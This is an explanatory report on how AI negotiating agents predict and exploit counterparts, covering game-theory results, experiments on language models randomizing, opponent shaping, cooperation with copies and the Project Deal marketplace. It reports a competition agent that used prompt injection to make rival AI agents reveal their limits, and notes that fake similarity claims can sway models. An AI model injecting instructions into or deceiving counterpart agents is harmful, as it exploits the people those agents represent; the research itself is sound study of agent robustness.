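In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. One player, the matcher, wins if the choices match, and the other wins if they differ. If the matcher predicts heads, it plays heads. An opponent that correctly predicts this plays tails, which makes the matcher's prediction wrong. The same problem arises if the matcher predicts tails. No pair of definite choices lets both players predict correctly and respond in their own interest.

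Bargaining has situations like this too. Suppose the seller's agent can exaggerate the condition of the laptop's battery, which gains the seller $40 at the buyer's expense if nobody notices. The buyer's agent can pay $10 for a battery report. If the report exposes a false claim, the seller has to correct it and pay the marketplace a $60 penalty. A buyer that expects exaggeration orders the report, and a seller that expects a report stays honest. But a buyer that expects honesty skips the report to save $10, and a seller that expects no report exaggerates.

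In the only equilibrium, both sides use mixed strategies, choosing at random with set probabilities. The report is worth its $10 price only if the chance of a $40 exaggeration is at least 25%, so at exactly 25% the buyer does equally well with or without it. If the buyer orders a report 40% of the time, exaggerating gains the seller 0.6 × $40 − 0.4 × $60 = $0 on average, the same as honesty. Neither side can then predict the other's next choice, even if it knows the other's probabilities.

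Each side's probability depends on the *other* side's payoffs. If the report cost $20, the seller would exaggerate half the time, but the buyer would still order it 40% of the time. People have trouble with this, and language models seem to as well.

### When agents can learn to predict each other

Kalai and Lehrer's 1993 theorem on "rational learning" applies to two players who always play a best response to their current beliefs. If both players' starting beliefs give some probability, however small, to the strategy the opponent is really using, both learn to predict the rest of the game, and their play comes to resemble an equilibrium. They learn to predict only what actually happens in the game, so a buyer's agent that never issues an ultimatum could predict every move the seller makes without learning how the seller would respond to one.

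That condition, known as a "grain of truth", is hard to meet when both players are learning. Foster and Young (2001), in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents*, give an example from matching pennies. Each player believes that the other plays heads with some fixed probability, and estimates it from past rounds. The estimate almost never makes heads and tails exactly equally good, so each player plays heads with certainty in some rounds and tails with certainty in others. Neither plays heads with a fixed probability, so each player's initial beliefs gave no weight to the other's actual strategy.

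Nachbar (1997), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, proved that the difficulty extends well beyond one bad set of beliefs. The theorem covers two players who know the payoffs, repeat a game forever, value later rounds less and play best responses to their beliefs. It concerns whether both players can learn to predict every strategy in some broad set, such as all strategies that depend only on the last ten rounds. The set must treat the players alike and include simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

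In repeated matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and some other games, no beliefs let both players predict every strategy in a given set and also find a best response within that set. The same holds in any repeated game where neither player has a choice that is always at least as good as the others, provided the players are impatient enough. For example, an agent that can predict every ten-round strategy needs a more complicated strategy to profit from its predictions, and its opponent isn't prepared for that more complicated strategy.

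Nachbar stresses that this makes failure possible but not inevitable. In *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, Norman (2022) replies that players need to learn to predict only optimal play, not every strategy in the set. He shows that they can do so in a class of games that includes coordination games.

Foster and Young's own theorem gives a more negative result but covers fewer games. They start with two-player games in which one player's gain is the other's loss and both players must randomize among all their choices in every equilibrium. They then change each payoff slightly, once and at random, and tell each player only its own payoffs. The players are perfectly rational and learn only from each other's moves. If the changes are small enough, then whatever learning rules the players use, it is practically certain that at least one never learns to predict the other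 and that play doesn't approach an equilibrium.

The proof relies on the fact that a perfectly rational player randomizes only between options that are worth exactly the same to it. When payoffs are randomly adjusted, the chance of an exact tie is zero, so at least one player must be making a definite choice that the other fails to predict. An early version of the article says this happens in almost every period, while the published abstract says only "a positive fraction of the time".

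Neither impossibility theorem rules out predicting a seller's agent. Real agents make mistakes, many don't learn from the buyer's moves at all, and a typical negotiation is far too short for long-run results to apply. Price bargaining is also partly a coordination problem, since both sides lose if they miss a deal. The theorems are a reason for caution in repeated contests between two capable learners with opposed interests. Foster and Young note that even in these contests, an outside observer may find regular patterns in the players' average behaviour. For example, a marketplace could correctly forecast that a quarter of battery claims will be exaggerated, even though no buyer can tell which ones.

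### Random play as a defence

As in rock-paper-scissors, an opponent can't exploit an agent that chooses its moves at random in the equilibrium proportions. But an agent that always plays this way can't exploit patterns in its opponent's play either.

Joshua Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested whether language models can defend themselves in this way. They played a version of matching pennies in which one prize varied. With a base prize of $100 and the varied prize at its highest, the payoffs to the row player and the column player were:

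| | Column plays Left | Column plays Right |
|---|---|---|
| Row plays Top | $800, $100 | $100, $200 |
| Row plays Bottom | $100, $200 | $200, $100 |

In equilibrium, Row plays Top only half the time, even though the $800 prize makes it look attractive, because that probability leaves Column indifferent between Left and Right. Column plays Left one time in eight. If the prize were $200, Column would play Left half the time, and Row would still play Top half the time.

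Six models took part, including Claude Haiku 5.5, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash. When they reasoned before answering, they played Top in 95% to 99.7% of cases with the large prize. In an earlier experiment, 96% of people did the same. A column player who knew this could earn $195 or more per game by always playing Right, compared with $150 in equilibrium.

When the prizes were symmetric, the models almost always chose whichever option the prompt listed first. The experiment listed Top first in half the prompts, so the models played Top half the time, as theory requires. An overall frequency of 50% can therefore occur even when an opponent could predict nearly every choice.

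In a sample of their reasoning, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.8 worked out the equilibrium probabilities every time but still argued for a single choice, so the models' difficulty wasn't mainly with the mathematics. When Foster removed the opponent and told the models what probabilities to use, Haiku and Gemini always chose whichever option was meant to be more likely, even if its stated probability was only two thirds. Showing the models their past choices made most of them alternate between two equally likely options, which is another pattern an opponent could learn.

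A tool that returned random numbers nearly solved this simpler task, cutting the average error from 15–19 percentage points to 3 or less. It didn't fully solve the game, because the models could choose not to use it. Gemma 4 drew a number in 98% of decisions when the prizes were symmetric, but in only 7% when they weren't. With the tool available, an opponent who had learned the habits of Gemma 4, Qwen3.8, Gemini or Nemotron 3.5 could still earn about 4% to 14% more than in equilibrium. Against Haiku and Luna, any gain was too small to detect.

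Copies of a model share such habits, so what an opponent learns from one buyer's agent may help it against thousands of others. Foster calculated the gains from recorded choices, without a live opponent trying to find the patterns, so it isn't clear how quickly a retailer's agent would discover them. The buyer's side can avoid much of the risk by having the scaffold make the random choice instead of the model. If the agent should order a battery report 40% of the time, the scaffold can draw a random number and tell the model whether to order one.

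### Steering what an opponent learns

An opponent can also exploit an agent that learns from experience by acting now to influence what the agent learns, and profiting later. Researchers call this opponent shaping. LOLA (2018), a well-known early method, calculated how the shaping agent's moves would change the learner's next update, but it required knowledge of the learner's learning rule and accounted for only one update ahead.

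Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tried a method for language models that needs no such knowledge. They trained pairs of very small models (Gemma 2 2B) to earn as much as possible in simple repeated games. The ordinary learner updated after every 20 rounds. The shaper updated only after five such blocks, so its training rewarded moves that benefited it after the opponent had changed. Its prompt also included a running count of past outcomes.

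| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Its opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Stag hunt | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cut back its cooperation, held it steady for a while to keep the opponent cooperating, and then slowly withdrew almost all of it. The opponent ended up cooperating with an agent that nearly always defected. In matching pennies, the shaper won almost every round, yet both-heads and both-tails came up about equally often overall, so a simple count of heads and tails would have looked like equilibrium play.

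Shaping can also help both sides. In the stag hunt, both players do best by cooperating, but each is safer acting alone. Most pairs of ordinary learners settled on acting alone, while every pair that included a shaper learned to cooperate. When Garcia Segura and colleagues gave a shaper an extra reward for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, its opponent earned 2.86 per round instead of 1.

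The opponents in these games learned by updating their parameters, which a seller's agent normally doesn't do while it bargains. But a developer might later train the agent's model on its negotiations, and a scaffold that stores past deals also lets experience affect later prices. A buyer that refuses every first offer for months might teach such an agent to start lower. Nobody has shown that this works with a large model that exchanges messages, and the experiment allowed only two moves in each round. An opponent can also form wrong expectations without any training. In Payne's crisis games, GPT-5.2's earlier restraint misled the models predicting it.

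### Playing against a copy

Two agents that run on the same model may be able to predict each other without learning anything about the other. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that recent models consistently defect in a prisoner's dilemma played once. But if an agent knows that its counterpart will make the same choice it does, either both cooperate or both defect, and each does better if both cooperate.

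Philosophers disagree about whether an expected match between two agents' choices is a good reason to cooperate. According to causal decision theory, an agent should ignore the match because its choice doesn't cause the other agent's. According to evidential decision theory, it should treat its own choice as evidence of what the other agent will do.

When similarity is imperfect, whether to cooperate depends on what the counterpart does when it doesn't match. In Affonso's version, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Let *s* be the chance of a match. If a counterpart that doesn't match does the opposite, the expected payoff is 3*s* for cooperating and 5 − 4*s* for defecting, so cooperating is better only when *s* is above about 71%. If a counterpart that doesn't match always defects, the expected payoff is still 3*s*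 for cooperating but 1 for defecting, so cooperating is better when *s* is above about 33%.

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar their counterpart was, from 0% to 100%. Six always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation somewhere between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. GPT-5.4 mini always defected, often reasoning that it couldn't influence the other player. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most often, 70% of the time, when the stated similarity was 80%, and never cooperated when it was 100%. Assuming that more similarity always brings more cooperation would have led to wrong predictions about both models.

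*Towards Predictive Models of Strategic Behaviour in Large Language Model Agents* (Za, Panos and Čuhel, 2026) tested whether models cooperate with copies of themselves because they favour their own kind or because they expect matching choices. Across seven leading models and more than 200,000 decisions, models cooperated just as much with strangers as with copies when the counterpart's choices were correlated with their own. The expectation of matching choices therefore explained the cooperation better than shared identity did. A seller's agent that learns that the buyer uses the same model may not become any friendlier unless it also concludes that the two will choose alike.

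An opponent could fake similarity to exploit an agent that expects similar agents to act alike. Kundu and colleagues found that the way a similarity score was produced made little difference, and that Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 responded even to scores that were random noise. An opponent that merely announces "we are 95% similar" might get cooperation it doesn't intend to return.

Similarity is also less useful when agents are haggling over price. The buyer and seller have different instructions, so they face different choices even if they run on the same model. They may not split the surplus evenly either. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* found lopsided deals between copies of Qwen models.

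### Strategies written as code

Foster and Young's theorem assumes that players learn only from each other's moves. Agents that could read each other's strategies would have more information. Suppose the seller's program refuses anything below $720 until round 8 and then accepts anything above $660. A buyer's agent that can read the program can wait until round 8 and offer $661, without having to estimate the seller's limit or worry about bluffs.

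In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three language models describe strategies for group dilemmas in words and then translate them into Python. For a game with four players and seven rounds, they ran each program on all 5,461 possible histories of the other players' choices. This showed how the program would respond to every history before it played a real game. If a program chooses randomly, the test shows the probability of each move but can't determine which move it will make next.

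A price negotiation with 100 possible offers in each of nine earlier rounds has a billion billion possible histories. That is far too many to check one by one, so a reader of the code would have to test a sample or analyse the rules directly. If the code calls a language model to choose the next move, reading the code reveals only the limits the scaffold sets. The buyer also needs proof that the published program is the one running.

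Readable code can make promises and threats believable. For example, a program could cooperate if the other program is identical to itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they will cooperate, and neither can gain by submitting a different one. But an extra space in one copy would make both defect.

A more flexible program could run the other program and copy its choice, but if both do this, the simulations never end. One solution is for each program to cooperate immediately 5% of the time and run the other program the rest of the time. The chain of simulations then ends after about 20 steps on average, and both programs cooperate.

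Commitments can also conflict. If a buyer can see that the seller's program can't accept less than $725, the buyer is under pressure to pay $725. But if the buyer's program visibly can't pay more than $700, the two programs will fail to agree, even though both owners would have gained from any price between $650 and $800. Even if each program predicts the other perfectly, they can't reach a deal unless someone can still change the code.

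Programs may also contain mistakes that nobody notices. Willis and colleagues rejected code that crashed but kept code with faulty strategic logic, since real users might deploy it too. They point out that a fixed program can adapt during a game, but not to situations its rules don't cover. A seller's program written for falling offers might respond badly to a buyer who raises an offer and then withdraws it.

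Even programs that work as intended can produce poor results together. Willis and colleagues simulated users who tended to copy the model and the selfish or collective attitude of those who earned more. In larger groups, selfish strategies took over and total payoffs fell. Letting everyone read the programs would not remove the incentive to switch to a selfish strategy, because a user in a large group still earns more by contributing less.

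## Turning a prediction into a better agreement

A prediction helps a buyer's agent only if it leads to a better offer. In the simplest case, the agent makes a single take-it-or-leave-it offer. Suppose the buyer values an item at 100 and the agent predicts that the seller will accept 70 with probability 0.3, 80 with probability 0.6 and 90 with probability 0.9. The last column shows what each offer would be worth against a tougher seller, who is half as likely to accept 70 or 80.

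| Offer | Gain if accepted | Predicted chance | Expected gain | Expected gain, tougher seller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 30 | 0.3 | 9 | 4.5 |
| 80 | 20 | 0.6 | 12 | 6 |
| 90 | 10 | 0.9 | 9 | 9 |

The buyer offers 80 based on the prediction. If the true chance that the seller accepts 80 is 0.3, that offer gains only 6 on average, and 90 would have been better.

### Allowing for a wrong prediction

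Offering 80 is better than offering 90 if the seller is more than 45% likely to accept 80. A buyer that can't tell which kind of seller it faces can average the two sellers' chances of accepting 80, weighted by how likely each seller is. If it puts a 60% probability on the first seller, the average is 48%, so 80 is still slightly better. If that probability is 40%, the average is 42%, and the buyer should offer 90. A cautious buyer might offer 90 in both cases, because that offer's expected gain is 9 with either seller.

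Errors also do more harm than their average size suggests. The buyer picks whichever offer looks best, and an offer can look best because the predictor overrated it. Suppose all three offers are worth 9, and each estimate is independently equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. Seven times out of eight, the best-looking offer will seem to be worth 12. One remedy is to move the predicted chances towards the average for similar sellers before choosing.

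When the talks can continue after a refusal, the buyer also has to estimate what continuing is worth. de Avila-Armenta, Aquino-Ibarra and colleagues (2026), in *Before AI Agents Negotiate for Us*, built negotiating programs that score each possible offer this way:

expected value = chance of acceptance × value of the deal + chance of refusal × value of continuing

If continuing is worth more than 10 to the buyer in the example, 70 becomes the best offer even though the predicted chances haven't changed. A buyer that is too hopeful about later rounds will therefore start too low and hold out too long.

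One of these programs fits a straight line to the counterpart's past offers and uses it to predict what the counterpart will accept next. It then picks a price at random from those whose expected value is within 5% of the best. The random choice makes it harder for the counterpart to learn the program's pricing rule.

### Trading one term for another

When a deal has several terms, the buyer can look for a change that is worth more to the seller than it costs the buyer. Suppose the laptop's buyer and seller are close to agreeing on $700 with collection next week. The buyer's agent estimates that collection tomorrow is worth $60 to the seller, and the inconvenience would cost the buyer $10. If the buyer offers $670 with collection tomorrow, the seller gains $30 and the buyer gains $20.

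Tying each concession to something in return limits the damage from a wrong model of the other agent. If early collection is actually worth only $20 to the seller, the new offer is worse for it than the old one, and it will refuse. The buyer then loses a round but no money. Promising early collection first and hoping for a price cut later would be riskier, because the buyer would bear the $10 cost even if no cut followed.

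Cosentino and colleagues tested whether language models can make such trades when they know what the other side wants. They had copies of Qwen3-235B negotiate car sales with ten terms, including price, delivery, colour, warranty and servicing. They scaled the results so that 0 was the worst contract a party could get and 1 was its ideal.

In some conditions, one or both agents received a list that sorted the other side's wishes into critical, important and flexible. The prompt also advised informed agents to concede what the other side valued only in exchange for something they wanted themselves. There were 100 trials per condition:

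| Who knew the other side's priorities | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Sum | No deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Buyer only | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Seller only | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |

Telling the seller the buyer's priorities lowered the seller's utility from 0.446 to 0.402 and raised the buyer's from 0.650 to 0.719. The buyer's gain is more than three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 times its standard error, so the information may not have hurt the seller, but it is very unlikely to have helped the seller much.

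The utilities are averages over negotiations that ended in a deal, and more negotiations failed when only the seller was informed. If we count a failed negotiation as 0, the seller's average falls from 0.39 to 0.31, and the buyer's gain disappears. But the rise in failures may be due to chance. When the researchers reran the condition without information for a second experiment, the failure rate was 5% instead of 13%. They also repeated the study with DeepSeek-R1. Informing the seller left the failure rate almost unchanged, at 10% compared with 11%. The buyer's utility again rose by 0.07, and the seller again gained nothing.

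### Why knowing the priorities didn't help

The sellers had noticed the list. Cosentino and colleagues had a language model read the agents' reasoning and extract what each believed about the other side. A belief counted as correct if it named one of the other side's five most important features and the direction that side preferred, such as a lower price. Informed buyers passed 70% accuracy by the middle of the talks, and sellers improved more slowly. Even uninformed agents did better than chance.

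These scores show that agents took in the information, but they are weaker evidence that agents can infer preferences. Informed agents could repeat their list, and uninformed agents could score points by assuming that a buyer wants a low price.

Sellers went wrong in their offers, moving towards what they thought the buyer wanted, usually without gaining on the terms they cared about most. When the two sides wanted different options on features such as the car's model, interior or warranty, the buyer got its choice 63% to 91% of the time, depending on the feature. Sellers that gave way on the model or interior didn't get a higher price in return, and their average price was within $1,000 of the price in deals where the buyer gave way. When only one side was informed, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

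In 123 trials involving a sedan, the first price named predicted the final price better than either side's preferences did. The researchers didn't control the opening price, so they can't show that it caused the final one, but a later experiment fits that explanation. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) used reinforcement learning to train four sizes of Google's Gemma 4 as sellers, rewarding them for their own payoff in talks over seven to ten terms.

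With the more effective training setting, the two largest models learned to open with concrete terms. The 12-billion-parameter model did so in 77% of talks, up from 2%, and the 31-billion-parameter model in nearly all, up from 26%. Their opening terms would have given them about 0.75 on the same 0-to-1 scale, and the final deals gave them about 0.13 less. But the 4.5-billion-parameter model improved the most and opened with terms in only 21% of talks, so early offers can't fully explain the improvement. Even so, a buyer's agent may gain more from naming a low but plausible price first than from refining its estimate of the seller's priorities.

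Cosentino and colleagues also tried to correct the uncompensated concessions directly. Before each offer, both agents had to fill in a template with a feature to concede, a feature to demand in return and the resulting package. Among informed agents, the share of talks that failed rose from 13% to 20%, though the increase could be due to chance. The deals were no more efficient, in that they left about as much room to make one side better off without hurting the other.

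Sensible trades can conflict. In one example, a buyer offered a 15% down payment in return for a $7,000 trade-in allowance on its old car. The seller then offered to include accessories if the allowance went back to $5,000. Each proposal contained a concession and a demand, but the seller's demand reversed the buyer's. Knowing each other's priorities did make deals more efficient, so the information helped the pair even though it didn't help the side that held it.

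The prompts may have contributed to the sellers' generosity. Both sides were told that "Making a deal is important!" and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. That value was set at the worst possible contract, so agents had little reason to walk away. The two models also date from early 2025, and the LessWrong post *piearena language agents negotiating against yale mbas* reports that newer negotiation agents outperformed trained Yale MBAs.

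Tabacof and Joglekar's results are less encouraging about newer models. As sellers, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra scored 0.515 and 0.504, no better than the 0.525 scored by an untrained 12-billion-parameter Gemma. After training, Gemma scored 0.601. None of these sellers received the buyer's priorities, so the experiment doesn't show whether newer models use such information better.

### Where agents do exploit what they know

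In simpler games, language models can turn information into an advantage. Cosentino and colleagues cite work by Deng and colleagues (2024) in which models exploited private information when they bargained over price alone. Wang and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors players also learned to beat predictable bots. In both cases, the best way to use a prediction is easy to work out. A buyer that knows the seller's limit can offer slightly more, and a player that expects rock can play paper. With ten terms, an agent has to find a good package and then reach it through a series of offers.

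More reasoning helps in some games with several items. Hakimov, Bernard and colleagues, in *The Price of Thought* (2025), had copies of a model divide items that each copy valued differently. In English, turning on reasoning raised GPT-5's score from 32 to 88 out of 100. The score rewarded efficient deals and following the rules, so it doesn't measure how well one side exploited the other. The agents in the car sales also reasoned before each offer, so a lack of reasoning can't fully explain their results.

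Alternatively, a language model can estimate the seller's priorities while ordinary code searches for the best package. The car had only 810 combinations of model, colour, interior, warranty, servicing and accessories, so a program could quickly check every one at many prices. Hakimov and colleagues cite a 2024 experiment by Xia and colleagues in which code set the prices and a language model wrote the messages. This substantially increased the number of deals and the profit.

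### Stronger and weaker agents in Project Deal

Anthropic's Project Deal measured how much a better agent can be worth when the goods are real. In December 2025, Claude agents traded belongings on behalf of 69 employees, each with a $100 budget. The company ran four versions of the market at once. In two, everyone had Claude Opus 4.5, its leading model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model. People exchanged goods in only one version, an all-Opus one, which produced 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

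| Outcome | Estimated effect of having Opus instead of Haiku | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher | 0.030 |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower | 0.015 |
| Chance of selling an item | 6.6 points higher | 0.057 |

The *p*-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. The price differences are substantial given that the median item sold for only $12. Some items had much larger gaps. A broken folding bike sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's agent and $38 with Haiku.

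Telling an agent to bargain aggressively made no detectable difference. Aggressive sellers got about $6 more per item, but mainly because they had asked for higher prices in their interviews. Once Anthropic accounted for this, the difference shrank to about $1, which could easily have been chance. Aggressive buyers didn't pay less. A counterpart's tough language may therefore be a poor guide to the price it will accept, at least for agents like these.

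The people with weaker agents didn't seem to notice their disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 and Haiku's 4.06. Twenty-eight people had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other. When they ranked the results without knowing which model they had, 17 preferred their Opus results and 11 their Haiku results. This sample is too small to rule out a moderate preference for Opus.

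These results don't show that Opus did better because it predicted its counterparts better. Anthropic didn't measure the agents' predictions, and the models differ in many other ways. For example, Opus opened at $60 for a lab-grown ruby and sold it for $65 after several buyers bid, while Haiku opened at $40 and sold it for $35. A higher opening price and more interested buyers could explain that gap even if both agents predicted equally well. Anthropic also notes that the price estimates may be too high if Opus was better at finding promising trades. An experiment could isolate the effect of prediction by giving Opus's forecasts to Haiku and measuring how much of the gap closed.

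The stronger model doesn't have an advantage in every market either. *LLM Rationalis?* found that better models did not bargain better. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, however, replacing a GPT-5.2 buyer with the weaker GPT-5-mini lowered the buyer's share from 37.9% to 35.2% against the same seller. That pattern did not hold across companies, since Qwen3-Max had weak results as a seller.

### Pressing for more and losing the deal

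Pressing for a better price involves the same tradeoff as choosing between offers of 70 and 90. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) studied this tradeoff in a competition for which 278 people wrote prompts for negotiating agents. The agents held 180,098 negotiations over furniture, rental contracts and job offers. GPT-4.5 rated each prompt for warmth (such as friendliness and empathy) and dominance (such as firmness and assertiveness).

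Warm agents earned fewer points per deal than colder agents but more overall, because they reached more deals. Dominant agents got more out of each deal but ended more talks without one. People wrote their own prompts, so the warm prompts may have been better in other ways too. Jared Curhan, who helped run the competition, cautions in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when one side has very poor alternatives, because that side may keep negotiating however the other behaves.

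One of the agents that claimed the most value used prompt injection, meaning messages that work as instructions to the other side's language model, to make its counterparts reveal what they were prepared to offer, so it didn't need to predict their offers. This information was far more precise than the ranked lists in the car sales, and the agent had a simple rule for using it. If a counterpart then proposed something worse, the agent asked, "how am I supposed to do that?" But its counterparts' satisfaction was in the bottom 12% of the competition, which lowered its overall ranking. In repeated dealings, it might also have lost future business.

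The agent that earned the most points in negotiations covering several terms prepared at length before its first message. Its prompt told it to analyse its own goals, the value of each term, its price limits, the counterpart's likely priorities and possible strategies, and to keep this analysis hidden. It also ranked in the 99th percentile for the value the two sides created together, and only one other agent left its counterparts more satisfied. This is a promising example of using predictions to find better trades, but we can't tell how much of the agent's success came from analysing the counterpart.

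### When rivals want the same deal

A seller may be willing to accept an offer and still sell to someone else who offers more. Suppose the chance that no rival beats the buyer's offer is 10% at 70, 40% at 80 and 80% at 90. With the predicted chances of acceptance from the start of this section, the expected gains are 0.9, 4.8 and 7.2. The best offer is now 90, although nothing about the seller has changed.

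de Avila-Armenta and colleagues tested negotiating programs under this kind of competition. In their simulated freight market, shippers needed carriers to move their goods. Up to nine different programs on each side negotiated with everyone on the other side at once. A matching procedure then gave each participant at most one of its agreed deals, with shippers preferring the cheapest and carriers the best paid.

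The table shows how often five of the carrier programs won a match and how far above the route's reference price their prices were on average. A carrier without a match counts as $0.

| Carrier program | Balanced market | Carriers scarce | Shippers scarce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned in isolated deals | 62%, $90 | 84%, $142 | 16%, $41 |
| Learned with rivals present | 92%, $29 | 93%, $36 | 92%, $36 |
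| Samples the shipper's possible limits | 69%, $71 | 82%, $115 | 23%, $31 |
| Fits a line to the shipper's offers | 80%, $84 | 91%, $114 | 69%, $64 |
| Follows simple rules | 93%, −$46 | 93%, −$19 | 94%, −$62 |

The first program learned by negotiating with one shipper and no rivals, and was rewarded only for closing at a good price. It did best of all nine when carriers were scarce. When shippers were scarce, it still reached deals at high prices, but shippers usually had cheaper ones to choose from. The program that estimated each shipper's limit without considering other carriers had the same problem, and even a good estimate could lead it to make a losing offer.

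The first program did better than its low match rate suggests. It earned roughly $250 on each match it won when shippers were scarce, so its average of $41 still ranked fifth out of nine. The simple program won almost every time because it charged too little.

Training with rivals didn't solve the problem. The second program kept winning matches but gave up too much. As a shipper, it opened at about 94% of the most it could pay, and carriers accepted at once. De Avila-Armenta and colleagues trace this to a flaw in the training, which always gave the program the same value for how its other negotiations were going, so it couldn't learn to hold out when it had good alternatives. They haven't yet retrained it to confirm the explanation.

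Nine language models also competed in a smaller version of the market. They lost significantly in 32 of 36 comparisons with the two strongest programs and won none. But these were older open models with at most 72 billion parameters, and one failed mainly because it ran out of time on the researchers' computer. The prices were synthetic, and the researchers work for a company that develops freight-negotiation technology. The results are therefore better evidence of how competition changes a strategy's success than of which kind of agent to buy.

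### Who gains from better prediction

A more accurate prediction can create value or just transfer it. Suppose the laptop's seller has a limit of either $650 or $750, with equal probability, and the buyer can make one final offer. A buyer who values the laptop at $800 and can't tell which limit applies should offer $650. That offer gains $150 half the time and fails the other half, for an average gain of $75. Offering $750 would always succeed but gain only $50. A buyer who could predict the limit perfectly would offer exactly that amount and gain $100 on average. The seller would be no worse off, because it gains nothing above its limit in either case.

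Now suppose the buyer values the laptop at $900. Without a prediction, the best offer is $750, which the seller always accepts. The buyer gains $150, and the seller gains $50 on average ($100 if its limit is $650). With a perfect prediction, the buyer's average gain rises to $200 and the seller's falls to zero. No extra deals take place, so the buyer's extra $50 comes entirely from the seller.

Tabacof and Joglekar's trained sellers show the same range. With the lower learning rate, about 90% of the two largest models' gains came out of the buyer's share. With a rate three times as high, only about half did, and the two sides' combined payoff rose. Both versions were rewarded only for the seller's payoff, so neither had any incentive to leave the buyer better off. The sellers learned to bargain better in general, and the experiment doesn't show how much of that improvement came from better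 prediction.

Agents can also reach agreement easily and still miss possible gains. *From Chats to Markets* (2026) tested language models on 160 tasks and found that their deals were often inefficient and split the surplus unevenly. Knowing more about each other's priorities could help both sides, as it did in the car sales when both were informed.

Weak agents have the most to lose when their counterpart predicts better, because some accept deals that are worse than walking away. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, the weakest tier of models agreed to a contract that lost money for one side in 19.2% of negotiations. The rate was 0.6% for mid-tier models and zero for the top tier. A check in the scaffold can prevent such losses by rejecting any deal beyond the owner's limit. The check wouldn't stop a seller's agent from charging $795 to a buyer whose limit is $800, and Project Deal suggests the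 buyer might consider that price fair.

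## Testing whether a predictor understands other agents

To test how well a buyer's agent predicts a seller, we have to check its forecasts and whether it uses them, because a good price doesn't prove that it predicted well. Accurate forecasts are limited evidence of understanding, since simply counting the seller's past replies can also produce them. They are stronger evidence if they stay accurate with unfamiliar agents and in conditions where counting fails.

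### How to run a test

1. Choose one exact target, such as whether the seller's agent will accept the current offer in its next message. If the target is vague, such as whether the agent is "flexible", testers can decide afterwards what counts as correct.
2. Record each forecast before the counterpart moves. Also run some games without asking for forecasts, because asking can change how an agent plays. GPT-4.1 chose to work far more often in Sohail and colleagues' inspection game once it had to predict the employer's move first.
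3. Test on agents that contributed nothing to the training data, as Shapira and colleagues did with their student agents. A predictor that has trained on an agent's other games may only be recognising its habits.
4. Compare the forecasts with simple rules, such as always giving the average acceptance rate or expecting the counterpart to repeat its last move. Noise ceilings and questions about AI agents in general, both described earlier, are useful comparisons too.
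5. Vary the partners and the pressure on them. Mirakhor (2026), in *Towards Socially Intelligent Multi-Agent Systems*, gives an extreme example from Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a top score of 25. Agents trained with one method averaged 23.9 with their usual partners, but 3.1 with agents from separate runs of the same training.
6. Change the forecast and see whether the action changes. In the earlier example of a last offer, the buyer's agent should offer $700 when $660 has a 30% chance of acceptance. If we tell it that the chance is 80%, it should offer $660 instead. An agent that offers $700 both times isn't using the forecast.

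### Scoring the forecasts

Suppose a seller's agent accepts 90 of 100 offers. One predictor always gives a 0.9 chance of acceptance. Another gives 0.98 for each offer the agent goes on to accept and 0.6 for each one it goes on to refuse.

| Measure | Always 0.9 | 0.98 or 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct yes-or-no predictions | 90% | 90% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.036 |
| AUC | 0.5 | 1 |
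| Calibration error (lower is better) | 0 | 0.078 |

We count correct predictions by treating any probability above 0.5 as a yes. Both predictors then predict yes for every offer and get the same ten wrong. This count does not reflect how confident each predictor was.

The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with acceptance counted as 1 and refusal as 0. The constant forecast scores 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.09. The other predictor scores 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.6² ≈ 0.036, which is 60% lower. A Brier score means little without such a baseline, because the baseline depends on how often the agent accepts. If the agent accepted half of all offers, the best constant forecast would score 0.25.

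AUC measures only how the forecasts rank the offers. The second predictor gives every accepted offer a higher probability than every refused one, so it scores 1. The constant forecast gives all offers the same probability, so it scores 0.5.

Calibration error is the average gap between the stated probabilities and how often the predicted things happen. The constant forecast is perfectly calibrated because the agent accepts exactly 90% of offers. The second predictor is less well calibrated because the agent refuses every offer that this predictor gives a 0.6 chance of acceptance. The buyer can easily correct this error after noticing the pattern, but no correction can make the constant forecast show which offers will fail, because it gives every offer the same probability.

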